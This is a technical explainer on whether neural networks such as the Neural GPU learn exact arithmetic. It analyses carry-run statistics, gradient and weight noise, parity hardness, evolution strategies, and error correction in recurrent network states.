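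Structured probes are test inputs built to exercise cases that random sampling almost never produces, such as sums with long carries and products with padded zeros. Papazov and colleagues, comparing the Neural GPU with their own controllers, credit it with handling 2,000 bits on random problems, but at most 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication on structured ones. By this stricter measure, it did not generalise beyond its training length.

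### Why random sums miss long carries

In a random binary sum, a column has two 1s and starts a carry with probability 1/4, and has a single 1 and passes a carry on with probability 1/2. Counting the column where it starts, a carry run of at least k columns therefore begins at a given place with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1} = 2^{-(k+1)}.$$

An n-bit sum has n − k + 1 places where such a run could begin, so the expected number of them is $(n-k+1)/2^{k+1}$. (Price and colleagues give the probability as $2^{-k}$, which is twice as high but leads to the same conclusion.) For a test of 10,000 random 100-bit sums, the formula gives:

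| Length of run, at least | Expected number in 10,000 sums | Sums needed to expect one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 444 | 23 |
| 15 | 13 | 760 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 26,000 |
| 25 | 0.011 | 880,000 |
| 30 | 0.00033 | 30 million |

A test of this size has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no run of 20 or more. An adder that failed on every such run would probably get a perfect score, though its true accuracy on random 100-bit sums would be about 99.996%.

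Testing on longer numbers helps only a little. Doubling the length of the numbers doubles the places where a run of carries could begin, but each extra column in the run halves its probability, so the longest run typically grows by only about one column. Computer engineers studied the longest run early on because it determines how fast some adding circuits can work. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) traces the analysis to a 1946 report by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, who proved that the longest run in a random n-bit sum averages at most $\log_2 n + 1$. Donald Knuth later put the average at very nearly $\log_2 n - 0.67$, which is about 6 columns for 100-bit numbers and 10 for 2,000-bit numbers.

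The 2,000-bit sums that made the Neural GPU famous therefore typically contained no carry longer than about 10 columns, half the length of the longest training numbers. Only about one in a thousand such sums contains a carry of 20 columns or more. The tests showed that the network could line up matching digits 2,001 cells apart, which is a real achievement, but they showed very little about whether it could carry a 1 through 30 columns.

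The training sums had the same gap. In 10,000 random sums of each length up to 20 bits, one would expect about three runs of 15 or more columns, and the chance of a run of 20 is about 1 in 200.

Decimal addition suggests why the networks broke down on long carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of decimal digits, 45 total ten or more and start a carry, while 10 total exactly nine and pass one on. A carry run of at least k columns therefore begins at a given place with probability $0.45 \times 0.1^{k-1}$. For k = 7 this is about 1 in 2.2 million, very close to the 1 in 2.1 million for a binary run of 20, and these lengths are roughly where the networks typically failed in each base. The 20-bit limit on training numbers could explain the breaking point in binary, but a 20-digit limit can't explain the one in decimal, because numbers of that size have room for carries much longer than 7 columns.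 The decimal networks more likely failed because random training sums almost never contain carries longer than that. Both breaking points are rough, though, so the comparison is too.

### Exact rules or longer approximations?

Some seeds did much better than others, which raises the possibility that a few networks had learned addition exactly. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network's error rate passed 50%:

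- 94% of the networks broke at 7 to 9 digits.
- Almost all the others, 5.5% of the total, lasted to at least 33 digits.
- About 1% lasted to at least 52 digits.
- The best network lasted to 112 digits.

An exact adder would work at every length, and none of the 1,121 networks was reported to do so. If more than about 0.3% of runs produced exact adders, a sample this size would have at least a 95% chance of containing one. The distribution of breaking points also thins out gradually above 33 digits, roughly as a power law, with no cluster of networks that succeed at every length. The better networks in this experiment had therefore learned approximations that worked on longer numbers.

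Price and colleagues extrapolated the power law and roughly estimated that finding one network that handles 1,000-digit carries would take 200 million runs. The estimate is very uncertain, since a power law fitted only to the published figures for 33, 52 and 112 digits gives a few million. Either way, trying more seeds is a very inefficient way to get longer carries, and even a network that handled 1,000 digits would probably fail at some greater length.

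The gap between 9 and 33 digits still needs an explanation. The larger group failed on carries that fit easily within the training numbers, while the smaller group handled carries longer than any training number could contain. Memorised carry patterns would not extend that far, so the smaller group had probably learned to pass a carry along from column to column. Small numerical errors might build up as the carry travels and eventually make this procedure fail, much as "carry" can drift into "no carry" in a recurrent network, but the breaking points alone cannot confirm this.

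A more recent experiment shows that a network can have the right mechanism and still make mistakes. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) trained neural cellular automata, grids whose cells all follow one learned local rule, to add 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. The carry moved across the grid as a wave, and each extra bit in its path delayed the answer by about 3.5 steps. To test whether the wave mattered, they held one of the numbers stored in every cell at zero throughout the computation. In one 8-bit adder, 90% of the sums without a carry stayed correct, compared with 18% of those with a carry chain of three or more bits.

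When the two numbers were side by side on the grid, all ten 8-bit adders reached 100% on random test inputs during training. An 8-bit adder has only 65,536 possible inputs, so Zhechev and Walas could check every one. Of two 8-bit adders they retrained with the same code, one failed on 7 inputs and the other on 6. A test of 1,000 random sums would miss all 7 errors about 90% of the time. Three of the four automata tested on longer runs also lost most of their correct answers by step 256, twice the length of the longest training run. The learned rule moved carries correctly but did not preserve the finished sum.

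Making good runs more common did not make the networks exact either. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) changed the gates, the nonlinear functions and the training schedule so that binary multiplication took about 800 training steps to learn, compared with 30,000 for the original. All five of their networks got close to 100% of the output bits right on random 200-bit numbers. Whole answers were less reliable, because a single wrong bit makes the whole product wrong. On 2,000-bit numbers, the best network got 19 of 1,024 products wrong. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short products, sometimes on ones from the training set. Freivalds and Liepins hoped that more runs would produce a perfect network, but said it was unclear why some networks generalise and others do not.

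These results don't establish what the best networks of 2015 had learned. Price and colleagues tested networks they had trained themselves, and a few of Kaiser and Sutskever's 729 runs may have handled much longer carries than the typical run. An exact adder would make no errors on random 2,000-bit sums, but neither would an adder that fails on carries of more than 20 columns, in nearly every test of a few hundred sums.

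A network that applies a local rule on a grid can learn to add correctly, so that design does not explain the Neural GPU's failures. In *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) trained a neural cellular automaton with only 99 weights on 16-bit sums, and it then added million-bit numbers correctly. These included a million 1s plus 1, where the carry has to cross the entire number. That sum took 1,000,001 steps, while a random million-bit sum took 22, consistent with an average longest carry of about 19 columns.

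Wei's task was much easier to learn, however. The training data gave the correct next symbol for every cell at every step, so the network only had to learn a small table of local cases, and it rounded each cell to a definite symbol after every step. The Neural GPU was trained only on final answers and had to find its own way of representing a carry. Wei's result shows that gradient descent can learn a local rule that handles carries over any distance tested when the training data include each step. This suggests that the Neural GPU's errors came more from its training than from its grid design.

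## Does adding noise to gradients or weights help a network find the rule?

Kaiser and Sutskever attributed a large improvement in the Neural GPU to gradient noise together with dropout. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) tested gradient noise on several networks that learn to compute. In its largest experiment, the noise doubled the number of Neural GPUs that could multiply long numbers accurately. A year later, Price and colleagues found that gradient noise had almost no effect on the Neural GPU.

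### How much noise, and when

At training step t, Neelakantan and colleagues add an independent Gaussian random number to each entry of the gradient. Its variance shrinks as training goes on:

$$g_t \leftarrow g_t + N(0, \sigma_t^2), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{\eta}{(1+t)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.55.$$

Here η sets the amount of noise, not the learning rate, and they chose its value from 0.01, 0.3 and 1. With η = 1, the noise's standard deviation falls from 1 at step 0 to about 0.15 at step 1,000 and about 0.04 at step 100,000. In their experiments, noise that shrank during training worked better than constant noise.

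These amounts of noise are large compared with the gradient. Kaiser and Sutskever limited the length of the Neural GPU's gradient to 1. With about 30,000 weights, a gradient of that length has a typical entry of $1/\sqrt{30{,}000}$, or 0.006. If Neelakantan and colleagues kept the same limit, the noise was about 170 times as large as the gradient at the start and still 7 times as large at step 100,000. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction at every step. Over T steps, a steady gradient adds up in proportion to T, but the noise adds up only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. At the noise level of step 100,000, the two totals are equal after about 50 steps.

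Kaiser and Sutskever used a different schedule, in which the noise also depends on how well the network is doing:

$$\sigma_t = s \, e_t \, t^{-1/4}.$$

The constant s sets the scale of the noise, and $e_t$ is the share of outputs that contain an error. With s = 1, the standard deviation at step 100,000 is 0.06 if every output is wrong and 0.0006 if 1% are. The noise stops once every training answer is right. This prevents it from damaging a network that has learned addition, but it equally protects one that has learned a shortcut fitting all the short sums.

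### Two studies that disagree

Neelakantan and colleagues trained Neural GPUs to multiply 20-bit numbers and tested them on 200-bit numbers. They counted how many runs fell below various error rates:

| Error on 200-bit products | Runs without noise | Runs with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 28 | 58 |
| Below 2% | 90 | 159 |
| Below 3% | 172 | 282 |
| Below 5% | 387 | 570 |

They report 7,290 runs but don't make clear whether this is the total or the size of each group. With noise, the share of runs below 1% error rose from 0.4% to 0.8% if each group had 7,290 runs, or from 0.8% to 1.6% if the total was split equally. If the groups were equal and noise had no effect, a split of the 86 successes this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 experiments. The effect is probably real, but even with noise, at least 98% of runs failed.

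Two other designs gave similar results. The Neural Programmer answers questions about tables by choosing from a list of built-in operations. Across 72 combinations of settings with three seeds each, 1 of 216 runs reached 100% accuracy without noise, and 9 did with noise. The Neural Random-Access Machine, which reads and writes an external memory, had to find a given element of a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next. Across three settings with 100 seeds each, 4 of 300 runs were perfect without noise, and 34 were with noise. Most of the gain came from one setting, which went from 0 perfect runs to 22.

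Price and colleagues also ran their 13-task comparison with gradient noise. The shares of runs with less than 1% error were:

| Numbers per cell | Gradient noise | Training data | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | No | 70% | 41% |
| 24 | Yes | 72% | 43% |
| 128 | No | 99% | 53% |
| 128 | Yes | 100% | 53% |

They also noticed that the code Kaiser and Sutskever released had gradient noise switched off, although their paper called it important.

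Sampling error explains only part of the disagreement. Each percentage comes from about 195 runs, so the two-point gain for the smaller network is uncertain by about ten points either way. Noise could have helped moderately, but it could not have doubled the success rate from 41%. But an average over 13 tasks can hide a gain on one of them. If noise had raised the success rate on multiplication from 10% to 20% and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by less than one point.

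The starting conditions also differed, and this is probably the more important difference. Price and colleagues added noise to a setup that already worked fairly often, while Neelakantan and colleagues tried many settings in which success was rare. Their experiments on image classifiers suggest why this would matter. They trained networks with 20 hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, starting from different kinds of initial weights. The average accuracies over 40 runs, all with the same limit on gradient length, were:

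| Initial weights | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully scaled, first method | 92.1% | 92.2% |
| Carefully scaled, second method | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Simple random | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| All zero | 10.1% | 49.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. When all the weights are zero, every hidden unit outputs zero and the gradient for the weights is zero, so they don't change. Noise gets training started by, in effect, giving the network random initial weights. It did not help networks that already had good initial weights, or a shallower network with five layers. Noise also helped a question-answering network less when the network had a good start. It cut the error on new questions from 19.5% to 16.6% in ordinary training, but only from 10.9% to 10.8% when training began with an easier stage.

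The two studies are therefore compatible if noise mainly helps runs that would otherwise get stuck. The amount of noise may also have differed, since under Kaiser and Sutskever's schedule the noise fades as the errors disappear.

### Why escaping a bad start does not select the exact rule

Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that noise helps training escape local minima and plateaus. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, even though much better weights exist elsewhere. On a plateau, the loss is so flat that the gradient is almost zero. They compare the technique to simulated annealing, a search method that makes large random moves at first and smaller ones later. In support, they report that noise often lowered the loss on the training data itself, as one would expect if the main obstacle was finding any good solution.

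Suppose two settings of the weights both get every training sum right with almost no loss, but one adds exactly and the other fails on carries longer than 20 columns. The gradient is then close to zero at both. The added noise is drawn independently of the sums, so it has the same distribution at both settings and contains no evidence about long carries.

Noise can still favour one of them indirectly, through the shape of the loss around it. A random push is more likely to drive the weights out of a narrow valley than a wide one. The effect is easiest to calculate for weight noise, where the network computes with weights θ + σε and then returns to θ, and ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers. If σ is small, the average loss is approximately

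$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)] \approx L(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i^2}.$$

The first-order terms cancel because positive and negative changes are equally likely. The remaining sum measures how sharply the loss curves, so training with weight noise favors weights where the loss is flat. (With gradient noise, each random change instead stays in the weights until later steps correct it.) But L is the loss on the addition problems used in training, and exact addition need not lie in a flatter region of L than a rule that fails on longer carries.

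Making the training data easier to fit can make generalisation less common. Price and colleagues also tried batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages over a group of examples. In the smaller Neural GPU, it raised the share of runs that fit the training data from 70% to 85%, but lowered the share that worked on longer inputs from 41% to 26%. In the larger one, nearly every run fit the training data with or without batch normalisation, but adding it lowered the share that worked on longer inputs from 53% to 24%.

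Both groups also measured success on random inputs, which rarely expose failures on padded zeros or long carries. The doubling in the number of successful multipliers is therefore weak evidence that noise produces more networks that multiply exactly.

### Parity, where a little noise is too much

Noise can also hide the information that training needs. The standard example is parity, which is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each digit of a binary sum is the parity of three bits, $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$. In the general problem, only an unknown subset S of the n bits counts, and the learner has to work out S from examples.

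Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, does this easily. For three bits, suppose the examples are 001 → 0, 011 → 1 and 110 → 1. Since 001 gives 0, the third bit does not count. Since 011 gives 1, the second bit must count, and since 110 also gives 1, the first bit does not. The same reasoning works for any n, and the number of random examples needed is roughly proportional to n.

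Gradient descent runs into trouble because the average gradient contains almost no trace of S. Write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 standing for a 1, so that parity becomes a product, $p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. A simple loss for a network with output N(x) is $-\mathbb{E}[N(x)\,p_S(x)]$, which is low when the output agrees with the parity. Each entry of its gradient is then the average of $p_S$ times a function h that does not depend on S, namely the derivative of N with respect to one weight, up to sign. Different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, and together they satisfy

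$$\sum_{S} \big(\mathbb{E}\,[h(x)\,p_S(x)]\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[h(x)^2].$$

The sum has $2^n$ terms, one for each possible set, so for a typical S the gradient entry is about $2^{n/2}$ times smaller than the typical size of h. With 100 bits, that factor is about $10^{15}$. Noise a millionth the size of h would then be a billion times larger than the gradient, and averaging it away would take about $10^{18}$ steps.

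Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turn this into a limit on accuracy for networks of any design. Suppose each step averages the gradient over m new examples and adds noise of standard deviation σ. The probability of a correct answer after training is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + C\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here J is the total movement that the gradients would cause if the labels were random, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen target rules, which is $2^{-n}$ for parities. When m is very large, the bracket is tiny and the network can do little better than guess. For gradients averaged over all inputs, they prove that noise with a variance of just $2^{-n/10}$ is enough to prevent learning when n is large, unless the network, the number of steps or the step size is enormous. Gaussian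 elimination could still find the parity with the same amount of noise in the labels, because rounding the labels would remove it.

With m = 1, the limit generally rules nothing out. Abbe and Sandon also prove that gradient descent on one example at a time can learn parity, because a single example is not averaged with others that cancel it. Their proof uses a network built so that the training updates carry out an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination in its weights. This tolerates noise of up to $1/(n^2T)$ per weight and step for T examples, which is one in ten million for 100 bits and 1,000 examples. Larger random disturbances of the initial weights and the gradients can make even one-example training fail.

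These results concern an unknown S. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove that a single known target, such as the parity of all the bits, is also hard to learn for a standard network with one hidden layer and Gaussian initial weights. A designer who knows S could build a network that computes the parity exactly with one more hidden unit than there are bits in S. But noisy gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the size of S to make any meaningful progress, because the gradients are so small that the weights move almost at random.

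The initial weights can change this completely. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, start the hidden layer with weights that are each +1 or −1 at random. If a hidden unit's weights w differ from the input x in k places, then

$$w \cdot x = n - 2k, \qquad (-1)^k = \prod_i w_i \prod_i x_i.$$

The unit's total therefore determines k, and whether k is even or odd determines the parity of x. With enough hidden units, one step of gradient descent on the output weights then very likely gives a network that is correct on all $2^n$ inputs. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the initial weights shifts the total by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, while its possible values without noise are only 2 apart. Abbe and colleagues prove that learning still works when σ is at most a constant divided by n and fails when σ is a large enough constant, but they leave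 the range in between open.

So random initial weights, which helped the image classifiers, remove the one feature that makes parity learnable here. But parity is hard because the network receives all the bits at once, with a single answer. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), a recurrent network reads the bits one by one. After training on short sequences, it sometimes solves parity at every length tested, up to 10,000 bits. The parity of two or three bits gives a strong gradient, and a network that learns to update "even" or "odd" correctly can repeat that update for a sequence of any length.

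Addition is closer to this easier case, because most digits of a sum depend on only a few columns. The gradient for ordinary carries is strong enough to survive moderate noise. But carries that run through 20 or more columns are so rare in random sums that their correction has a weight of only about one in two million per place in the averaged gradient. As with parity, noise could hide the correction a network needs to learn addition rather than the shortcut. This is an inference from the theory, not a measured effect.

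### Random changes in place of gradients

Some methods use random changes to the weights as the whole training procedure. Ordinary training computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error. Evolution strategies instead run many copies of the network with slightly different weights, score each copy, and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, describe this as maximising the average score f of the perturbed copies:

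$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(\mu + \sigma v)], \qquad \nabla J(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[v\, f(\mu + \sigma v)],$$

where μ is the current weights and v is a list of standard Gaussian numbers. The second formula needs only scores, not derivatives, so f can have jumps. This makes it possible to train directly on whether an answer is right, which gives ordinary gradient descent nothing to follow.

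For example, suppose a network has one weight and scores 1 when that weight is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weight is −0.1, a tiny change doesn't affect the score. But with σ = 0.1, about 16% of the perturbed copies have a positive weight and score 1, so the average of v times the score is positive and the method increases the weight. If the weight starts at −1, a copy has about a $10^{-23}$ chance of succeeding, and the method learns nothing. The perturbations have to be large enough to reach a better answer by chance.

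The neural Harvard computer, a 2020 design, uses this freedom to learn algorithms. Its controller selects which memory locations to read and write and which operation to apply, while a separate arithmetic unit handles the data. The controller's choices are discrete, so backpropagation can't train them directly. Instead, training scores each perturbed copy by the share of steps it performs correctly, and moves on to longer problems once the current ones are solved without error.

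After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, 12 of 15 runs added all 50 test sums of 1,000 digits correctly. Sorting was harder, and 11 of 15 runs succeeded on the longest lists, each of which took more than a million correct steps. The developers attribute the failures to a mechanism that rewrites the memory location just read, making changes that are too small to matter in short problems but build up in long ones. When they replaced it with another way of writing to memory, all 15 runs passed the addition test, but the new version could no longer learn to sort.

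The evolution strategy's random perturbations explain only part of the success. They mattered mainly because they made a discrete design trainable. The arithmetic unit, which the developers designed or trained beforehand, could already add two digits and a carry, so the controller only had to learn where to find the digits and in what order. The controller also received a score for every step. When the developers put an older memory design, the differentiable neural computer, into the same system and trained it by the same method, none of its 15 runs could add 100-digit numbers.

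Without such a design, random perturbations do no better than backpropagation at finding rules. Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, trained recurrent networks with a related method. For each random list p of +1s and −1s, they compared the loss L at two opposite points and estimated the gradient as

$$\frac{L(\theta + \epsilon p) - L(\theta - \epsilon p)}{2\epsilon}\; p,$$

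averaged over up to 512 such lists per step. This "zeroth-order" method memorised a fixed batch of data in up to 19 times fewer steps than backpropagation, though each step required running the network 1,024 times.

They then trained networks to copy strings, reverse them and compute a running sum, using lengths of 1 to 10, and tested them on lengths of 11 to 60. The method matched or slightly beat backpropagation in most comparisons. But on copying and reversing, the loss on the longer strings stayed between 3.3 and 3.5 for nearly every network under either method. A network would get a loss of 3.4 by guessing evenly among about 30 symbols ($e^{3.4} \approx 30$). The networks had not learned to copy a string under either method, so their similar results are not evidence that either method finds rules.

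Evolution strategies also now work on much larger networks. Sarkar and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies per step to train a recurrent language model that computes entirely with 8-bit integers. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation. The two models also differ in design, so the difference in loss can't be attributed to the training method alone, but the result shows that random perturbations can train a large discrete network from scratch.

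Such runs need many copies because a random direction contains little information about any one weight. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses Sarkar and colleagues' more efficient way of generating perturbations, which builds each one from a few columns of random numbers. For an m by n weight matrix, ordinary Gaussian perturbations have a variance factor of mn + 1, and using r columns instead adds 2(m + n + 1)/r. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and r = 1, the increase is 0.4%. The factor is still about a million, so reducing the typical error of the estimate to the length of the gradient itself takes about a million perturbations.

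Network size also limits how large the perturbations can be. A Gaussian perturbation of d weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Sarkar and colleagues prove that for a broad class of scores, σ has to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the network grows, or the updates may become unstable. When σ shrinks that fast, the updates converge to the ordinary gradient. Training a large network this way therefore follows nearly the same path as gradient descent, which gives no additional reason to expect exact addition instead of another rule that fits the same short sums.

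## Does disturbing the internal state make the computation more exact?

Unlike gradient noise, state noise disturbs the numbers a network is computing with, such as its record of the current carry. It could therefore help correct the small errors that build up in a network's internal state and can make the network fail on long inputs even when it follows the right rule.

### How small errors build up

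Suppose a network stores the carry as a single number, 0 for "no carry" and 1 for "carry", and reads anything above 0.5 as a carry. At each step the number picks up an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If nothing removes these errors, their total after $t$ steps has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{t}$. After 25 steps that is 0.5, the distance from either state to the threshold, so the network misreads the carry 16% of the time.

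If the network also rounds the number to the nearer of 0 and 1 after every step, an error matters only when a single step moves the number more than 0.5 towards the other state. A move that large is more than five standard deviations and happens about 3 times in 10 million steps.

| Noise per step | Steps until the accumulated drift reaches 0.5 | Average steps per error with rounding |
|---|---|---|
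| 0.2 | 6 | 160 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 3.5 million |
| 0.05 | 100 | $10^{23}$ |

When the noise is halved, a memory that accumulates errors lasts only four times as long, but errors can become practically impossible in a memory that rounds.

People normally switch the noise off after training, but a trained network's weights are never perfect. If they shift the stored carry by 0.001 in the same direction at each step, the total shift is 0.02 after 20 steps, too small to change any answer, but 0.5 after 500 steps. Ordinary training on short sums does very little to fix this, because the shift barely affects the loss. With noise of 0.1 per step, a network that accumulates errors starts to misread carries on short sums too, which raises its loss. A network that corrects its state at every step avoids this increase, and the same correction removes the small shifts that imperfect weights cause.

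An adding network has to preserve a carry only along a carry run, and the longest run in a random 20-digit sum averages about 4 columns. Over that distance, noise of 0.1 per step makes an uncorrected memory wrong about 0.6% of the time, so even typical training sums give some signal.

### Which networks can correct themselves

Some networks cannot learn this correction because of the form of their update. Many recent recurrent networks, including the Mamba family of language models, use an affine update, meaning that for a given input symbol, the new state is a matrix times the old state, plus a constant. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that such a network cannot correct errors between states it has to preserve.

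The one-number carry shows why. In a column with the digits 0 and 1, the carry passes through unchanged, so the update h → ah + b must send 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Sending 0 to 0 requires b = 0, and sending 1 to 1 then requires a = 1. The update therefore leaves every number as it is, including a carry that has drifted to 0.9. The general proof is just as short. If h → Ah + b leaves two states c and c′ unchanged, subtracting one equation from the other gives

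$$A(c - c') = c - c',$$

so an error in the direction from one state to the other also passes through unchanged.

A nonlinear update can avoid this. For example, h → tanh(3h) has two stable states, at about −0.995 and 0.995. If the stored number shifts from either state toward zero by 0.2, one update reduces the error to about 0.012.

Chung and colleagues trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo six, and tracking the order of three objects as they are rearranged. Two designs with nonlinear updates stayed at least 90% accurate up to 1,000 symbols on every task. Mamba, which has affine updates, never stayed that accurate beyond 60 symbols. Some other affine networks stayed that accurate up to 1,000, mostly on parity.

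Chung and colleagues tested error correction directly by adding Gaussian noise to the state at step 20 of the three-object task. The networks with nonlinear updates quickly removed the error. In the affine networks, it either grew or faded along with the rest of the state, which also weakened the memory. The error grew in the affine design that had lasted longest on this task, so reaching 1,000 symbols did not show that a network could correct errors.

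An affine network can still compute correctly for a very long time if its errors are small enough. The controllers of Papazov and colleagues have updates that are linear in the state, yet they correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. Adding numbers of that length takes tens of millions of steps because the controller crosses between the two numbers for every digit. Some steps may also erase accumulated errors, since an input that sends several states to the same next state removes the differences between them. Papazov and colleagues proved that the discrete machines they extracted from these controllers are exact. Their proofs for the neural controllers rely on assumptions about stability, which they support with experiments.

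### Early experiments and theory

Researchers studied drift in recurrent networks long before these designs existed. Jim, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, observed that a network typically cannot return to exactly the same internal state and tends to wander away from the states it has learned. They added noise to the weights, but fresh noise at every step also disturbs the state. If S is the network's output, ε is its error and $W_{t,i}$ is weight i as used at step t, then noise of standard deviation σ changes the average loss from $\epsilon^2/2$ to approximately

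$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{t,i}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_{t,i}}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\epsilon\sum_{t,i}\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial W_{t,i}^2}.$$

The middle term penalises a network whose output is sensitive to small disturbances at any step. Training can reduce this penalty by pushing the internal units to the flat ends of their S-shaped activation function, where a change in a unit's input barely affects its output. Such units, called saturated, behave almost like binary switches. The last term shrinks as the error falls, and Jim and colleagues argue that it helps training find promising weights early on.

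They tested networks on a four-state machine that accepts binary strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The training set contained all 1,023 strings of up to 9 symbols, and the full data set included strings of up to 12. They compared eight kinds of noise, with 500 runs for each setting. Fresh noise added to the weights at every step worked best. Noise proportional to the weights did less well, which they attribute to it penalizing the large weights that saturation requires. When they added the same random change again at each step of a string, no run converged.

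In *An analysis of noise in recurrent neural networks*, Jim, Giles and Horne (1996) extended the experiments to a randomly generated six-state machine, but said it was unclear how saturation would affect other types of problem. The strings in the 1995 experiments were also too short to show what happens over hundreds of steps.

Theoretical work from the same period explains why finite-state machines suit noisy networks. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its internal states to mimic those of the smallest machine for the task. A recurrent network that adds binary numbers exactly must therefore have states equivalent to "carry" and "no carry". He also concluded that a network with noise in its state can perform only finite-state computations, and corrected an error in that proof in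 1998. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved a similar limit for a broad class of analogue computers, however small the noise. Roughly, noise blurs nearby values together, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many values of a bounded state.

This limit does not affect addition with aligned digits, which needs only two states. No finite-state machine can perform long multiplication, so a noisy network needs storage for it that grows with the input, such as the Neural GPU's grid.

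Gaussian noise is even more restrictive because it occasionally produces a very large error. *On probabilistic analog automata* cites a result by Maass and Sontag that networks with Gaussian-like noise can recognise only "definite" languages, where the answer depends on a fixed number of the most recent symbols. For example, with noise of 0.1 per step, the memory that rounds to 0 or 1 flips about three times in 10 million steps, after which it is right only 50.2% of the time. Turning the noise off after training removes this limit.

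### Dropout and cutoffs in the Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever disturbed the Neural GPU's state with dropout, setting 6%, 9% or 13.5% of its numbers to zero at every step. Only a few of their 729 runs generalised reasonably well without dropout, but many more did with it, and they worked on longer inputs. No network learned to multiply 2,000-bit numbers without dropout. They suggest that the network learns to store information redundantly, so that losing one number does not matter.

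Repeated dropout can also destroy the memory it is meant to protect. At a constant rate of 9% per step, a stored value has only a 2% chance of remaining untouched for 41 steps, the number needed for two 20-bit numbers. Freivalds and Liepins note that Kaiser and Sutskever had to lower the rate for longer sequences. They instead applied dropout of about 10% only to newly computed values, so that it could not erase what a cell was keeping. This worked better than the original method, and training without dropout worked worst.

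Kaiser and Sutskever also made the gates more digital by replacing the usual σ(x) with 1.2σ(x) − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1. The new gate is exactly 1 once x reaches about 2.4, where the ordinary gate is only 0.917. A cell whose gate stays at 1 keeps all of its original contents, but at 0.917 it would keep just 3% of them after 40 updates.

Price and colleagues removed dropout and the cutoff one at a time. The table gives the share of runs with less than 1% error. The last column is based on the assumption that every run that worked on longer inputs also fit the training data.

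| Numbers per cell | Version | Training data | Longer inputs | Share of fitted runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Standard | 70% | 41% | 59% |
| 24 | Without dropout | 83% | 35% | 42% |
| 24 | Without cutoff | 58% | 29% | 50% |
| 128 | Standard | 99% | 53% | 54% |
| 128 | Without dropout | 100% | 46% | 46% |
| 128 | Without cutoff | 99% | 45% | 45% |

Removing dropout from the smaller network made the training data easier to fit, but a smaller share of the networks that fit it generalised, as we would expect if dropout rules out fragile solutions. Generalisation also fell in the larger network. Each drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, although both are in the same direction. In both networks, the cutoff affected generalisation more than dropout did.

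Freivalds and Liepins went further and replaced all the S-shaped functions with straight-line versions that reach their limits exactly. They found this to be their most important change. With the usual smooth functions, their networks fit the training set easily but generalised poorly to 200-bit numbers. A unit stuck at its limit has zero gradient and cannot learn, so they also added a small penalty on units pushed too far towards or past their limits. Training was unstable without this penalty.

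### Forcing the state to be discrete

In a simple recurrent network, noise can produce nearly discrete states by itself. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added noise just before the tanh function:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} \odot X + b),$$

where X is a list of fresh Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. If the input to tanh is near 0, a disturbance of 0.5 changes the output by about 0.46. If the input is 3, the same disturbance changes it by less than 0.01. Training therefore pushes the active neurons towards −1 or +1. Multiplying the noise by the neuron's previous value spares the neurons that the network does not use.

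One of their networks learned to add numbers in base 4, with the digits in aligned pairs. Only 6 of its 20 neurons were active, and their values fell into 14 tight clusters. Just one neuron fed back into the next step, so it presumably held the carry. After a random disturbance, the state returned to a cluster within a few steps.

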